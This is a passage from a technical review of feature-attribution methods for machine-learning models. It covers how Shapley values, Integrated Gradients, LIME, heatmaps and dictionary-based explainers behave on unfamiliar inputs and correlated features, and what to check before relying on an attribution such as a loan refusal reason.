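For exact Shapley values, the variance rose more than fivefold, so the standard deviation of a typical score rose from about 0.008 to 0.020. SmoothGrad averages Integrated Gradients over noisy copies of the input. Its variance did not rise on this dataset but roughly doubled on the other two.

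Some of this rise follows from the definition of OOD. Because of efficiency, models that disagree about the total of the scores $\phi_i$ must also disagree about at least some of the scores. With $d$ features, and variances taken across the models,

$$\sum_i \text{Var}(\phi_i) \geq \frac{1}{d}\,\text{Var}\Big(\sum_i \phi_i\Big).$$

Selecting the cases with the greatest disagreement about the prediction therefore raises the minimum possible disagreement about the scores, but it doesn't determine how much the actual disagreement rose.

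The reverse does not hold, because models can make the same prediction but have different explanations for it. The retrained models with weights $1+a$ and $1-a$ all predict 4 at (2, 2) but predict $4a$ at (2, −2). Only the second input would count as OOD, because only there do the predictions differ, yet the models' interventional scores vary equally at both inputs.

This definition of OOD also differs from the usual one. The training and test cases came from a random split of the same dataset, so no test case came from a new population. A case can have a high variance because it lies near the boundary between two classes, or because similar people in the training data had different outcomes. An input far from all the training data can have a low variance if the models extrapolate in the same way. For example, an ensemble in which every model had learned $f = x_1$ would have zero variance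 at (2, −2).

Shaikhina and colleagues conclude that attributions fail on uncertain cases. Their variance results support a narrower claim, that the explanation of an uncertain prediction depends on which model was trained. This is a finding about the models' guesses, since each score may be exactly right about its own model. The faithfulness results could have shown that explanations misdescribe the model, but the correlations were already near zero for ordinary cases, which left almost no room for a decline. Such low correlations also cast doubt on the test. In a linear model, as in the loan test, interventional scores match the effects of setting features to their averages, so the correlation would be 1. Boosted trees are not linear, but a correlation near zero is surprisingly low.

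A theorem in the same paper supports this reading. When an ensemble averages its members' predictions, its Shapley values equal the average of the members' Shapley values, because the Shapley formula only adds and multiplies by fixed weights. The averaged scores therefore describe the ensemble exactly, no matter how widely its members disagree. Shaikhina and colleagues suggest reporting the spread alongside the scores. Readers would then know that the prediction may be a guess, without being led to think that the scores are false.

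### A heatmap gives little warning

Most users have only one model, not an ensemble, and may hope a heatmap will reveal when a picture is unlike the model's training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested this with small pictures of clothing. They explained each picture using a network trained on clothing and networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet photographs. A network trained only on digits has to guess when given a picture of a shirt.

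They compared each pair of heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity, on which identical heatmaps score 1, and the rank correlation of the pixels' scores, which is about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The table gives averages over 190 pictures for four of the 15 methods.

| Method | Digit network: visual similarity | Digit network: rank correlation | ImageNet network: visual similarity | ImageNet network: rank correlation |
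|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| LIME | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

For most methods, the maps looked alike but ranked the pixels in unrelated orders. The low rank correlations are expected, because networks trained for different tasks compute different functions and should produce different scores. The problem is that a person sees a plausible outline of a shirt in either map. Part of the resemblance may come from the picture itself. For instance, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives every black background pixel a score of zero, whatever the network. That can't be the whole explanation, since plain gradients have no such rule and also produced similar maps.

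Guided Backprop is an exception because its maps barely depend on much of the network. In another test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights in a network's upper layers with random ones, and the maps from Guided Backprop and several related methods hardly changed. Such maps misrepresent the network on ordinary inputs as well as unusual ones.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs with the predicted breeds and heatmaps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. In one condition, the dogs belonged to breeds absent from the training data, so the predicted breeds were wrong. The participants did not recommend the classifier, but they gave the wrong predictions as their reason, not the heatmaps.

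This worked because people can recognise a wrongly labelled dog. Someone who can't check the label would have to rely on the heatmap, which the clothing experiment suggests would not help much. Adebayo and colleagues did not test such a task, and they leave open whether people would still rely on labels in a subject they know nothing about.

### Faithfulness scores can rise in a new domain

In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) tested whether attributions for text become less faithful to the model on unfamiliar data, which neither the ensembles nor the heatmaps show. They trained the language model BERT on one of six collections of reviews, then explained its predictions on that collection and on two others without retraining. In many cases faithfulness appeared to rise outside the training domain, although they had expected it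 to fall.

One of their measures was a version of comprehensiveness. They masked the top-scoring words, divided the fall in confidence by the fall when the whole text is blanked out, and averaged this ratio over several amounts of masking. They also computed it for randomly chosen words. The table shows results for a model trained on Yelp business reviews. DeepLift compares the network's internal activity with its activity for a blank input, and scaled attention multiplies the network's attention to each word by a gradient.

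| Test data | Accuracy (F1) | Random words | DeepLift | Integrated Gradients | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (training domain) | 96.9 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 86.8 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 88.6 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

DeepLift's raw faithfulness score was higher on film reviews than on the reviews used for training, but the score for random words rose by the same amount, so DeepLift's lead stayed at 0.04. Random words scored higher outside the training domain in 10 of the 12 transfers, so a rise in the raw score is weak evidence that the attribution method is more faithful there.

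One possible reason is that the measure divides the fall in confidence by the gap between the model's confidence on the full text and on a blank one. Suppose the model is 98% confident on a familiar text and 50% confident on a blank one. If masking some words lowers its confidence by 6 points, the score is $0.06/0.48 = 0.125$. If the model is only 80% confident on an unfamiliar text, the same 6-point fall gives $0.06/0.30 = 0.2$. The model may also be more sensitive to any masking on unfamiliar texts, which would raise the scores of both random and chosen words.

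Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend trusting a method in a new domain only if it beats random words, and the larger its lead, the better. Integrated Gradients was weak in all 18 combinations of training and test data, with a lead of 0.02 to 0.08. Its average lead was about 0.05 in the training domain and 0.04 outside it. DeepLift sometimes did worse than random words. Scaled attention always beat them, and its lead grew in six transfers, shrank in five and stayed the same in one. The study found no sign that explanations generally become much less faithful to the model when the domain changes. But the model's accuracy on film reviews fell by 8 to 10 points, so more of the explained predictions were wrong.

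Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025) report a much larger decline on images, but without a random baseline, in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*. They studied methods that explain a network's output by selecting the most important regions of a picture. The network was trained to recognise bird species. The insertion score is the network's average confidence as these regions are added one by one, and the deletion score is its average confidence as they are removed. Good explanations have high insertion scores and low deletion scores.

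| Test pictures | Insertion, existing method | Deletion, existing method | Insertion, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds from the same collection | 0.725 | 0.027 | 0.737 |
| Birds from another collection | 0.523 | 0.017 | 0.556 |
| Objects other than animals | 0.311 | 0.026 | 0.349 |
| Distorted pictures of the original birds | 0.368 | 0.018 | 0.380 |

The insertion and deletion scores both fell. Gupta and colleagues take the lower insertion scores as evidence that the explanations degrade, but lower deletion scores count as an improvement. Both would fall if the network were simply less confident about unfamiliar pictures. Suppose a set of regions keeps the average confidence at 80% of the network's confidence in the whole picture during insertion, and at 3% during deletion. The insertion and deletion scores are then 0.72 and 0.027 if the network is 90% confident in the whole picture,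 but 0.32 and 0.012 if it is 40% confident, even though the explanation is equally good.

They also object that the selected regions often include irrelevant background. That is a fault if the network ignored the background. But if the network used the background to make its guess, a faithful explanation should include it, and a map that covered only the bird would be wrong.

The new method favours regions where the network's response stays stable under small random changes to its weights. Comparing the two methods on the same pictures is fairer than comparing different sets of pictures, because the network and its confidence are the same. The new method scores better by this measure, but the gain is much smaller than the drop between familiar and unfamiliar pictures. In a second experiment, on object detection, the new method again raised insertion scores but in most cases worsened deletion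 scores.

### Explainers with training data of their own

Integrated Gradients does not learn from data, so it can be applied to any input. Some newer explainers of language models are trained, so an unusual input may be unlike the training data of both the explainer and the model. A sparse autoencoder, for example, learns a dictionary of directions in a model's internal activity and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers use these directions, rather than input words, as the features of the explanation.

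Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, argue that a new kind of text can rotate the main directions of a model's activity away from those that the dictionary covers. They call the mismatch the faithfulness gap:

$$\Delta = \|\Pi_{\text{OOD}} - \Pi_{\text{dec}}\|_F,$$

where $\Pi_{\text{OOD}}$ projects an activation onto the main directions for the new text, $\Pi_{\text{dec}}$ projects it onto the main directions of the dictionary, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Suppose all the activity for the new text lies along one line, and the dictionary covers one line at an angle $\theta$ to it. The gap is then $\sqrt{2}\sin\theta$, and the dictionary misses a share $\sin^2\theta$ of the activity's squared size. At 30 degrees it misses a quarter.

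As Lim and colleagues made the shift more severe in a small artificial network, both the gap and the dictionary's reconstruction error grew. Their repair rotates the dictionary onto the main directions for the new text, then refits it to reproduce the new activations. It needs about 2,000 activations and no labels, and takes half a second for the small language model GPT-2.

Each step was tested on prompts designed to make models state falsehoods. The explainer was a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and describes what one part of the model does to its input. Comprehensiveness here is how much the model's output changes when the 32 most important features are removed.

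| Dictionary | Faithfulness gap | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotated only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refitted only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotated and refitted | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Closing the gap completely made the explanation much less faithful by this test. The gap measures whether the dictionary as a whole covers the right directions, and a dictionary can do that while its individual features point the wrong way. "Faithfulness gap" is therefore a misleading name, although the gap does limit how well the dictionary can reconstruct the activity.

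In one example, GPT-2 was about to predict "American". With the original dictionary, its three selected features appeared to push the model away from nationality words, with a combined score of −0.55. After the repair, the same features at the same strengths scored +1.39. The model had not changed, so at least one of these explanations must be wrong about it, rather than accurately describing a guess the model made.

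The benefit varies widely. On financial filings, the repair doubled the transcoder's comprehensiveness for Pythia-1.4B, from 0.83 to 1.65. For a sparse autoencoder on the larger Llama-3.1-8B, comprehensiveness rose only from 0.789 to 0.794. These comparisons also lack a random baseline. If refitting makes the dictionary's directions longer, removing even randomly chosen active features would have a larger effect.

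### Using attributions to detect a shift

If unusual inputs change the attributions, a change in attributions might reveal that the inputs have changed. This would be useful for a lender, for instance, who may not learn for years which new borrowers default. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, propose the following check for a model in use:

1. Compute Shapley values for held-out data from the original population and for the new data.
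2. Train a simple classifier to tell which of the two datasets each set of scores came from.
3. If the classifier does no better than guessing, conclude that the model is using its features in the same way as before.

Shapley values can reveal a change in correlation that tests on individual features miss. Mougan and colleagues simulated two independent features, trained boosted trees on an outcome equal to their product plus noise, and then raised the correlation to 0.2. Each feature's own distribution stayed the same, and with 50,000 rows from each population, tests on the individual features did not detect the change ($p = 0.33$ and $0.60$). The same tests on the Shapley values gave $p$ below $10^{-147}$. For a perfect model, each feature's interventional Shapley value is $x_1x_2/2$, whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 when the correlation rises to 0.2.

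A test on the predictions would have caught this change too, but it can miss others. Suppose the model is $x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1$ between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2 in the training data. If the two ranges swap, the predictions have the same distribution as before, but the score of $x_1$, which was between −0.5 and 0.5, is now between 0.5 and 1.5. Attributions can also prevent false alarms. When Mougan and colleagues shifted a feature that had no relation to the outcome, a test on the inputs detected the shift, but the Shapley values and predictions stayed the same.

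The method can also miss some shifts. Suppose the model is $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ and the correlation between the two features falls from 0.9 to 0. The interventional scores are $x_1/2$ and $x_2/2$, and neither score's distribution changes, so a linear classifier would find no difference. But the variance of the predictions falls from 0.95 to 0.5, which a test on the predictions could detect.

Mougan and colleagues trained a model on 2014 census data from California to predict who had a commute longer than 20 minutes, then applied it to 2018 data from California and elsewhere. The explanations changed least for California and most for Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference. This order is plausible but does not show that the predictions for Puerto Rico were worse. Mougan and colleagues state that their method can't predict a loss of accuracy or detect a change in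 how the outcome depends on the features. For example, if the same kinds of people applied for loans but began to default for different reasons, the model's inputs, predictions and Shapley values would all look normal.

Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, uses the same comparison to check whether a model treats social groups differently. In both uses, the comparison is between whole populations and doesn't show whether a particular case is unusual.

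*NERO* (2025) applies a related idea to single medical images, using the relevance of individual neurons to detect unfamiliar ones. In its examples, the maps for familiar images were strong and focused on anatomical landmarks, while those for unfamiliar images were weaker and more diffuse. This seems to conflict with the clothing experiment, but *NERO* compares different images in one network, while Adebayo and colleagues compared different networks on one image. The detector had caught the unfamiliar images in *NERO*'s examples, so they don't show what the maps look like when it misses one. A diffuse map may be a useful warning, but a focused one is not evidence that the network has seen anything similar.

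## How often are attributions wrong when the right answer is known?

To count wrong attributions, researchers need cases where they know the right ones. They can generate outcomes from a formula they chose, explain a model whose formula they can read, or edit real data so that a model can succeed only by using a planted feature.

Even when the right answer is known, a wrong score has three possible causes. In the running example, the outcome is $x_1$ plus noise, so the right scores at (2, 2) are 2 for $x_1$ and 0 for the other feature.

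- The model may have learned something else. If it learned $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$, its interventional Shapley values are 1.8 and 0.2, which are wrong about the formula behind the data but right about the model.
- The software may have estimated the scores badly. If the model is $x_1$ but the background rows happen to have an average $x_1$ of 0.1 instead of 0, then $x_1$ gets 1.9.
- The method may measure something different. Conditional Shapley values for the model $x_1$ are 1.1 and 0.9, however carefully one computes them.

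Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, criticise many earlier benchmarks for tabular data because they define the right answer independently of the model. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for building such tests on time series, reports a similar objection from critics, that the planted answer may not match what the model learned. One solution is to run each test twice, as *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) does. The first run explains the true formula itself, so no error can come from a trained model. The second explains a model trained on data from that formula, and any additional error comes from the model.

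### The Bank of England staff test

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino generated two datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20 and a few much stronger pairs. They chose this pattern to resemble credit-risk and economic data. In both datasets, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

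They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network on each dataset. They ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes as one feature varies. The true ranking was the order of the coefficients in the weighted sum. They repeated the experiment 500 times and used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely each method's ranking matched the true one for the top 10 features.

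With independent features, agreement was close to 1 and varied little. With correlated features, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs agreement was negative. Features among the three strongest often dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no effect on the outcome moved up. If ten features are ranked only against each other, an agreement of 0.8 means they are typically about two places from their correct position, and 0.3 means more than three.

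The "true" ranking describes how Cickovic and Serafino generated the data, not what each model had learned. Their test therefore shows only that the rankings miss what drives the outcome, which doesn't establish their claim that the methods obscure what drives a model's behaviour. A random forest may have used a proxy for one of the strong features, and a high score for the proxy would then describe the forest correctly.

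The error probably comes from the trained models. When features have the same variance, SHAP and permutation importance rank the features of a linear formula by the size of their coefficients, however strong the correlations, so both methods would have found the right order if applied to the formula that generated the data. Sampling noise in the scores is an unlikely explanation because it would also have lowered agreement on the independent data. The remaining explanations are that the models learned different weights or extrapolated badly to synthetic inputs, and the test can't distinguish between them.

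Cickovic and Serafino conclude that even mild correlation seriously damages attributions. But features can depend on each other much more strongly than a median pairwise correlation of 0.20 suggests. For example, if a feature has a correlation of 0.3 with each of ten mutually independent features, each of the ten explains only 9% of its variance, but together they explain 90%.

### Is the model or the method to blame?

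Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*. They simulated maps of sea-surface temperature with 460 ocean cells, using correlations estimated from real measurements. The outcome was a sum of 460 functions, one for each cell, so a cell's correct score was the value of its own function. They made nine increasingly correlated versions of the data and trained ten networks on each version at each of four sample sizes, 360 networks in all.

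Stronger correlation did not reduce the average match between SHAP's scores and the correct ones. With 1,000 training samples, the match improved at first, perhaps because smoother input maps were easier to learn from. But the match also varied much more, from good on some maps to poor on others. With a million samples, the networks learned the formula almost perfectly, and the scores were close to correct at every level of correlation.

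Krell and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned different functions and that SHAP described those functions fairly accurately. The results with a million samples are strong evidence for this, because the errors nearly disappeared even though the correlations were just as strong. Two faithfulness tests, which replaced cells with other values and compared the change in output with the scores, also gave similar results at all levels of correlation.

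Weaker evidence comes from Krell and colleagues, who computed SHAP values for whole blocks of cells and found them nearly identical to the sums of the values for single cells. They took this as a sign that correlation had not distorted the scores. But if a network has learned a sum of separate contributions, as these networks were trained to do, the two calculations agree whatever the correlation. The comparison can reveal interactions between cells, but it provides little evidence about correlation.

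Scores for blocks of 2 × 2 cells matched the correct answer much better than scores for single cells, because a network that relies on a neighbour of the correct cell is often still relying on the correct block. The match was also better where the ten networks agreed, so disagreement could serve as a warning when the right answer is unknown. Krell and colleagues caution that this relationship needs testing on other data and types of network.

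Krell and colleagues also found a separate estimation error in SHAP. Its scores for the same network and map changed from run to run with 1,000 or 5,000 network evaluations, and became stable at 10,000. LIME's scores had practically no agreement with the correct ones, so the researchers left it out of the analysis.

### Reading the right answer from the model

Taking the right answer from the model itself rules out learning errors. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) used models that add up separate terms, such as $x_1 + e^{x_4}$, so they could read off each term's contribution. If a term combined several features, they compared its value with the sum of those features' scores. A method could therefore divide the credit wrongly among those features and still be scored as fully correct.

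They measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 when two sets of scores are proportional and 1 when they are unrelated. The table gives results for two models of Boston house prices and a network that classifies handwritten digits. A generalised additive model adds up smooth curves, and SHAPR is a conditional version of SHAP.

| Model | LIME | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, generalised additive model | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
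| House prices, neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

SHAP was nearly perfect on all the tabular datasets, but on 2,000 artificial formulas its error grew with the number of features and the complexity of their interactions. When a model is a sum of separate terms, interventional Shapley values measure exactly the contributions that Carmichael and Scheirer counted as correct. The low errors therefore show that the software estimated those values well, but they don't show that those values are right for every purpose.

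SHAPR should do worse than ordinary SHAP here even if it computed conditional values exactly, although the result surprised Carmichael and Scheirer. In the running example, the correct scores are 2 and 0 and the conditional scores are 1.1 and 0.9, which gives a cosine distance of 0.23. That is slightly more than SHAPR's error on the house-price network and about twice its error on the generalised additive model.

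Some of LIME's error has a similar cause. Suppose a term is $x^2$ and the input is $x = 1$, so the term contributes 1. The best straight line close to that point is $2x - 1$. Carmichael and Scheirer multiplied LIME's slope by the feature's value, which gives 2. The remaining −1 is the line's intercept, which isn't attributed to any feature.

### A correction without a measured error

*Corr-SHAP* (El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues, 2026) adapts SHAP to correlated features. It assumes that the features are jointly normal, fills in unknown features with their expected values given the known ones, and samples sets of highly correlated features less often. It then reweights the results to correct for this uneven sampling.

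El Hamdi and colleagues' first simulation has 1,000 rows and ten features. The first four features form a chain with correlations of about 0.99, and the outcome depends only on whether $x_1$ is positive. Corr-SHAP spread the credit over all four features. Leverage SHAP, another way of estimating Shapley values, gave almost all of it to $x_1$, and two other methods concentrated it on $x_1$ or $x_2$. El Hamdi and colleagues call the concentrated scores a failure and the even ones correct.

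That judgment depends on the standard chosen. The formula uses only $x_1$, so Leverage SHAP came closest to the right answer by Cickovic and Serafino's standard. Splitting credit evenly is reasonable by the world standard. El Hamdi and colleagues' second simulation is less open to dispute because its outcome depends equally on all five correlated features.

For both simulations, they report how large Corr-SHAP's scores for the top features were relative to other methods' scores, but not the error before or after the correction. The median ratio to Leverage SHAP was 0.54 in the first simulation and 0.72 in the second. The ratio to Kernel SHAP, the standard sampling method, was 1.00 in both. A smaller score is not necessarily more accurate, so these ratios do not support the claim that Corr-SHAP is more faithful.

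Leverage SHAP and Kernel SHAP estimate the same values, so a new method should have about the same ratio to each. The difference between the ratios suggests that at least one set of SHAP estimates was poor or that the scores were in different units.

Filling in expected values can itself introduce an error that more sampling would not remove. Suppose the model is $x_1^2$, the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 0.9, and only $x_2 = 0$ is known. The expected value of $x_1$ is 0, so Corr-SHAP's default setting uses an output of 0. But $x_1$ still varies around 0 with a variance of 0.19, so the correct conditional average output is 0.19.

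### What remains when the stand-ins are gone

Correlation in real data can make the correct attribution uncertain. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which the background perfectly indicated whether the animal was a dog or a bird, and assumed that a correct attribution should highlight only the background. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) found that a network trained on those pictures could also reach high accuracy from the animal alone, so nobody could know in advance whether it used the background or the animal.

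Zhou and colleagues removed this ambiguity by assigning random labels to photographs of birds, so that nothing in the original pictures could predict the label. They then altered part of each picture in one class with a watermark, noise, blur, or a change in brightness or hue. A network could do better than guessing only by detecting the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, and for these, attribution methods should have placed almost all the attribution inside the altered area.

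None of the five methods consistently achieved this. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its credit inside areas that covered 40% of the picture. Random scores would have put 40% there, so SHAP got about halfway from chance to a perfect result. An average pixel inside the area received 3.3 times as much credit as one outside it.

The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although the network uses absence to assign a picture to the other class. SHAP also gave more credit to watermarks in larger type, while the other methods showed no consistent trend. SHAP's trend is a drawback for anyone looking for hidden flaws in a dataset, because people are most likely to have missed the least visible ones.

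The remaining 31% of SHAP's credit is only an upper limit on one kind of error. Random labels stopped the original picture from predicting the class, but neighbouring pixels were still correlated. A network can therefore tell whether part of a picture is unusually bright by comparing it with the rest. The rest is then a suppressor variable, which deserves some credit by the model standard. SHAP also hid parts of the pictures to compute its scores, so unrealistic inputs may have contributed to the error.

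A test on text showed a clearer failure. Zhou and colleagues assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. A network reached over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Some researchers treat attention weights as attributions, but the articles received only 8.6% of the network's total attention, close to their 7.9% share of the words.

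*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports another difference between presence and absence. The test used 100 pairs of texts that differed by a small edit, and SHAP scored a language model's internal features rather than words. The probability that a feature affected by the edit outranked a random one was 0.79 when the edit inserted something and 0.52 when it removed something, where 0.5 is chance. The known answer was imperfect, because the model's output moved in the expected direction in only 70% of the insertions and 77% of the removals.

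### The theorem about random guessing

Attributions can mislead even when features are not correlated. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied what people can infer from a score about the effect of small changes to an input. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would help, and a hospital may want to know whether a watermark affects a diagnosis at all.

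The theorem covers methods that satisfy efficiency, which Bilodeau and colleagues call completeness, and linearity. Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Interventional Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Conditional Shapley values lack this kind of linearity when features are correlated, because they give $x_2$ credit when the model is $f = x_1$.

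Two conditions must also hold:

- At least part of the baseline, which for SHAP is the background data, lies outside the small range of changes that the user cares about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple straight-line behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

The distant baseline is what causes the trouble. With a single feature, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, efficiency forces the score to be $f(1) - f(0)$. Consider three models:

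| Model | Score at $x = 1$ | Effect of a small increase in $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | Output rises |
| $2x$ up to 0.5, then flat at 1 | 1 | No change |
| $3x$ up to 0.5, then $2 - x$ | 1 | Output falls |

All three have the same score, so no rule based on the score can distinguish them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under the two conditions, one can build such pairs for any score. A user who knows only that the model belongs to this set is therefore not guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

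The theorem's guarantee covers the worst case, so it does not imply that scores are wrong half the time. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average result for a simple family of models, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Under their conditions on the baseline, the score and the model's slope at $x = 1$ have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. For example, if $n = 2$ and the baseline values have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75, the score is $0.25a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

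They tested the practical effect on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the network responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. Integrated Gradients generally worked better with a baseline that set all features to their minimum than with one that set them to zero.

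Defenders of these methods can reply that the scores were never meant to predict the effects of small changes. Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to give credit to a feature whose effect has levelled off, as in the second model in the table. Krell and colleagues set the theorem aside because their test measured contributions relative to a baseline, not responses to change. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on a baseline is a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the scores as the only correct ones.

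The reply is a sound defence of the mathematics, but people do use the scores to predict changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a trial's result. The theorem shows that this conclusion does not follow.

A more reliable way to learn how a model responds to a change is to make the change and run the model. To find out whether a feature matters near an input, Bilodeau and colleagues sample $n$ nearby values and check whether any of them changes the output by more than $\varepsilon$. This never raises a false alarm, and the probability of detecting a real effect is at least

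$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the range and $L$ is the steepest slope the model can have. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs are enough for a 92% chance of detection. The cost rises exponentially when several features can change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that the same settings require about 20,000 runs to exceed 90%.

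Direct queries work better because they measure the effect the user asked about. When features are correlated, changing one alone can still produce an unrealistic input, although small changes reduce that risk.

### Why there is no single error rate

The results of these tests have different units and different chance levels. A rank agreement of 0.3 does not mean that 70% of the scores are wrong, and putting 69% of the credit in the right area would be no better than chance if that area covered 69% of the picture. The tests also use conflicting definitions of the right answer. For the model $f = x_1$ with a highly correlated $x_2$, scores of 2 and 0 would be perfect in Carmichael and Scheirer's test but would fail under El Hamdi and colleagues' rule.

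The tests also don't come from a representative sample of models in use, so an average would not describe any real population. The survey by Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of datasets, and scores have higher variance for uncertain inputs. Both findings measure disagreement between models, not error, because each model's scores may be correct.

| Test | What counted as right | Result | Likely sources of error | Why it is not a general error rate |
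|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cickovic and Serafino | Order of the coefficients behind the data | Agreement near 1 without correlation, typically 0.3 to 0.8 with it | What the models learned and how they extrapolated | Measures order, not the size of the scores |
| Krell and colleagues | Each cell's contribution to the outcome | Steady average match but a wider spread; near-perfect match with a million samples | Mainly what the models learned | Depends on the amount of training data |
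| Carmichael and Scheirer | Contributions in the model's own formula | Distance of 0.000 to 0.049 for SHAP and 0.062 to 0.949 for LIME | Poor estimation, or a method that measures something else | Covers only models that add up separate terms |
| El Hamdi and colleagues | Even sharing among correlated features | Scores 0.54 and 0.72 times those of Leverage SHAP | Not separated | Compares two methods with each other, not with a right answer |
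| Zhou and colleagues | All credit inside the altered area | 69% for SHAP, in areas covering 40% of the picture | Poor estimation, unrealistic inputs or suppressors | Chance level depends on the size of the area |
| *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* | Edited features rank above random ones | 0.79 for insertions and 0.52 for removals | Not separated | Chance is 0.5, and the known answer is imperfect |
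| Bilodeau and colleagues | The model's response to small changes | SHAP and Integrated Gradients near chance in almost all tests | Scores that measure something else | Applies only to predicting small changes |

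## What should be checked before relying on an attribution?

Since attributions have no general error rate, anyone who wants to rely on one has to check it for the case at hand. The checks work best in this order, because each depends on the ones before it:

1. State the question: what this model does, how the features relate to the outcome, or what any good model would need.
2. Choose a value function and a baseline that fit the question.
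3. Measure how strongly the features depend on each other.
4. Check whether the input being explained resembles the training data.
5. Check whether the explainer's synthetic inputs do.
6. Score strongly dependent features as a group.

### A refused loan

Suppose a lender's model predicts the log-odds of default, relative to an average applicant, as

$$f = 2r - a + m,$$

where $a$ is the loan amount, $r$ the monthly repayment and $m$ the number of recently missed payments. All three have mean 0 and variance 1. The loan amount and the repayment have a correlation of 0.9, and missed payments are independent of both. The lender refuses an applicant with $a = 2$, $r = 2$ and $m = 1$, whose score is 3. Retraining on another sample might produce $g = r + m$, which also gives this applicant a score of 3.

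| Calculation | Loan amount | Repayment | Missed payments | Amount and repayment as a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional, model $f$ | −2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Conditional, model $f$ | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1 | 2 |
| Interventional, retrained model $g$ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Interventional, model $f$, compared with barely approved applicants | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The right attribution method depends on the question. A lender writing a refusal letter has to explain a specific decision, so it needs interventional values for $f$, the model in use. An economist studying why people default wants to learn about the world, and conditional values come closer to describing it. A team deciding whether to keep collecting the loan amount should retrain the model without it. Anyone who wants a feature ranking that holds beyond one model should average the scores over many retrained models.

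**The baseline.** The last row compares the applicant with people the lender only just approved, whose average values are 1.5, 1.5 and 0. Missed payments are now the main reason, because these people also had large loans. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records and compared each refused applicant with 50 barely approved ones, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant. Switching between these two groups changed the main reason for 32% of refusals. Replacing the trained model with the true formula behind the data changed it for only about 7%. US credit rules describe comparisons both with all applicants and with those near the cut-off, so a lender has to choose one and state it.

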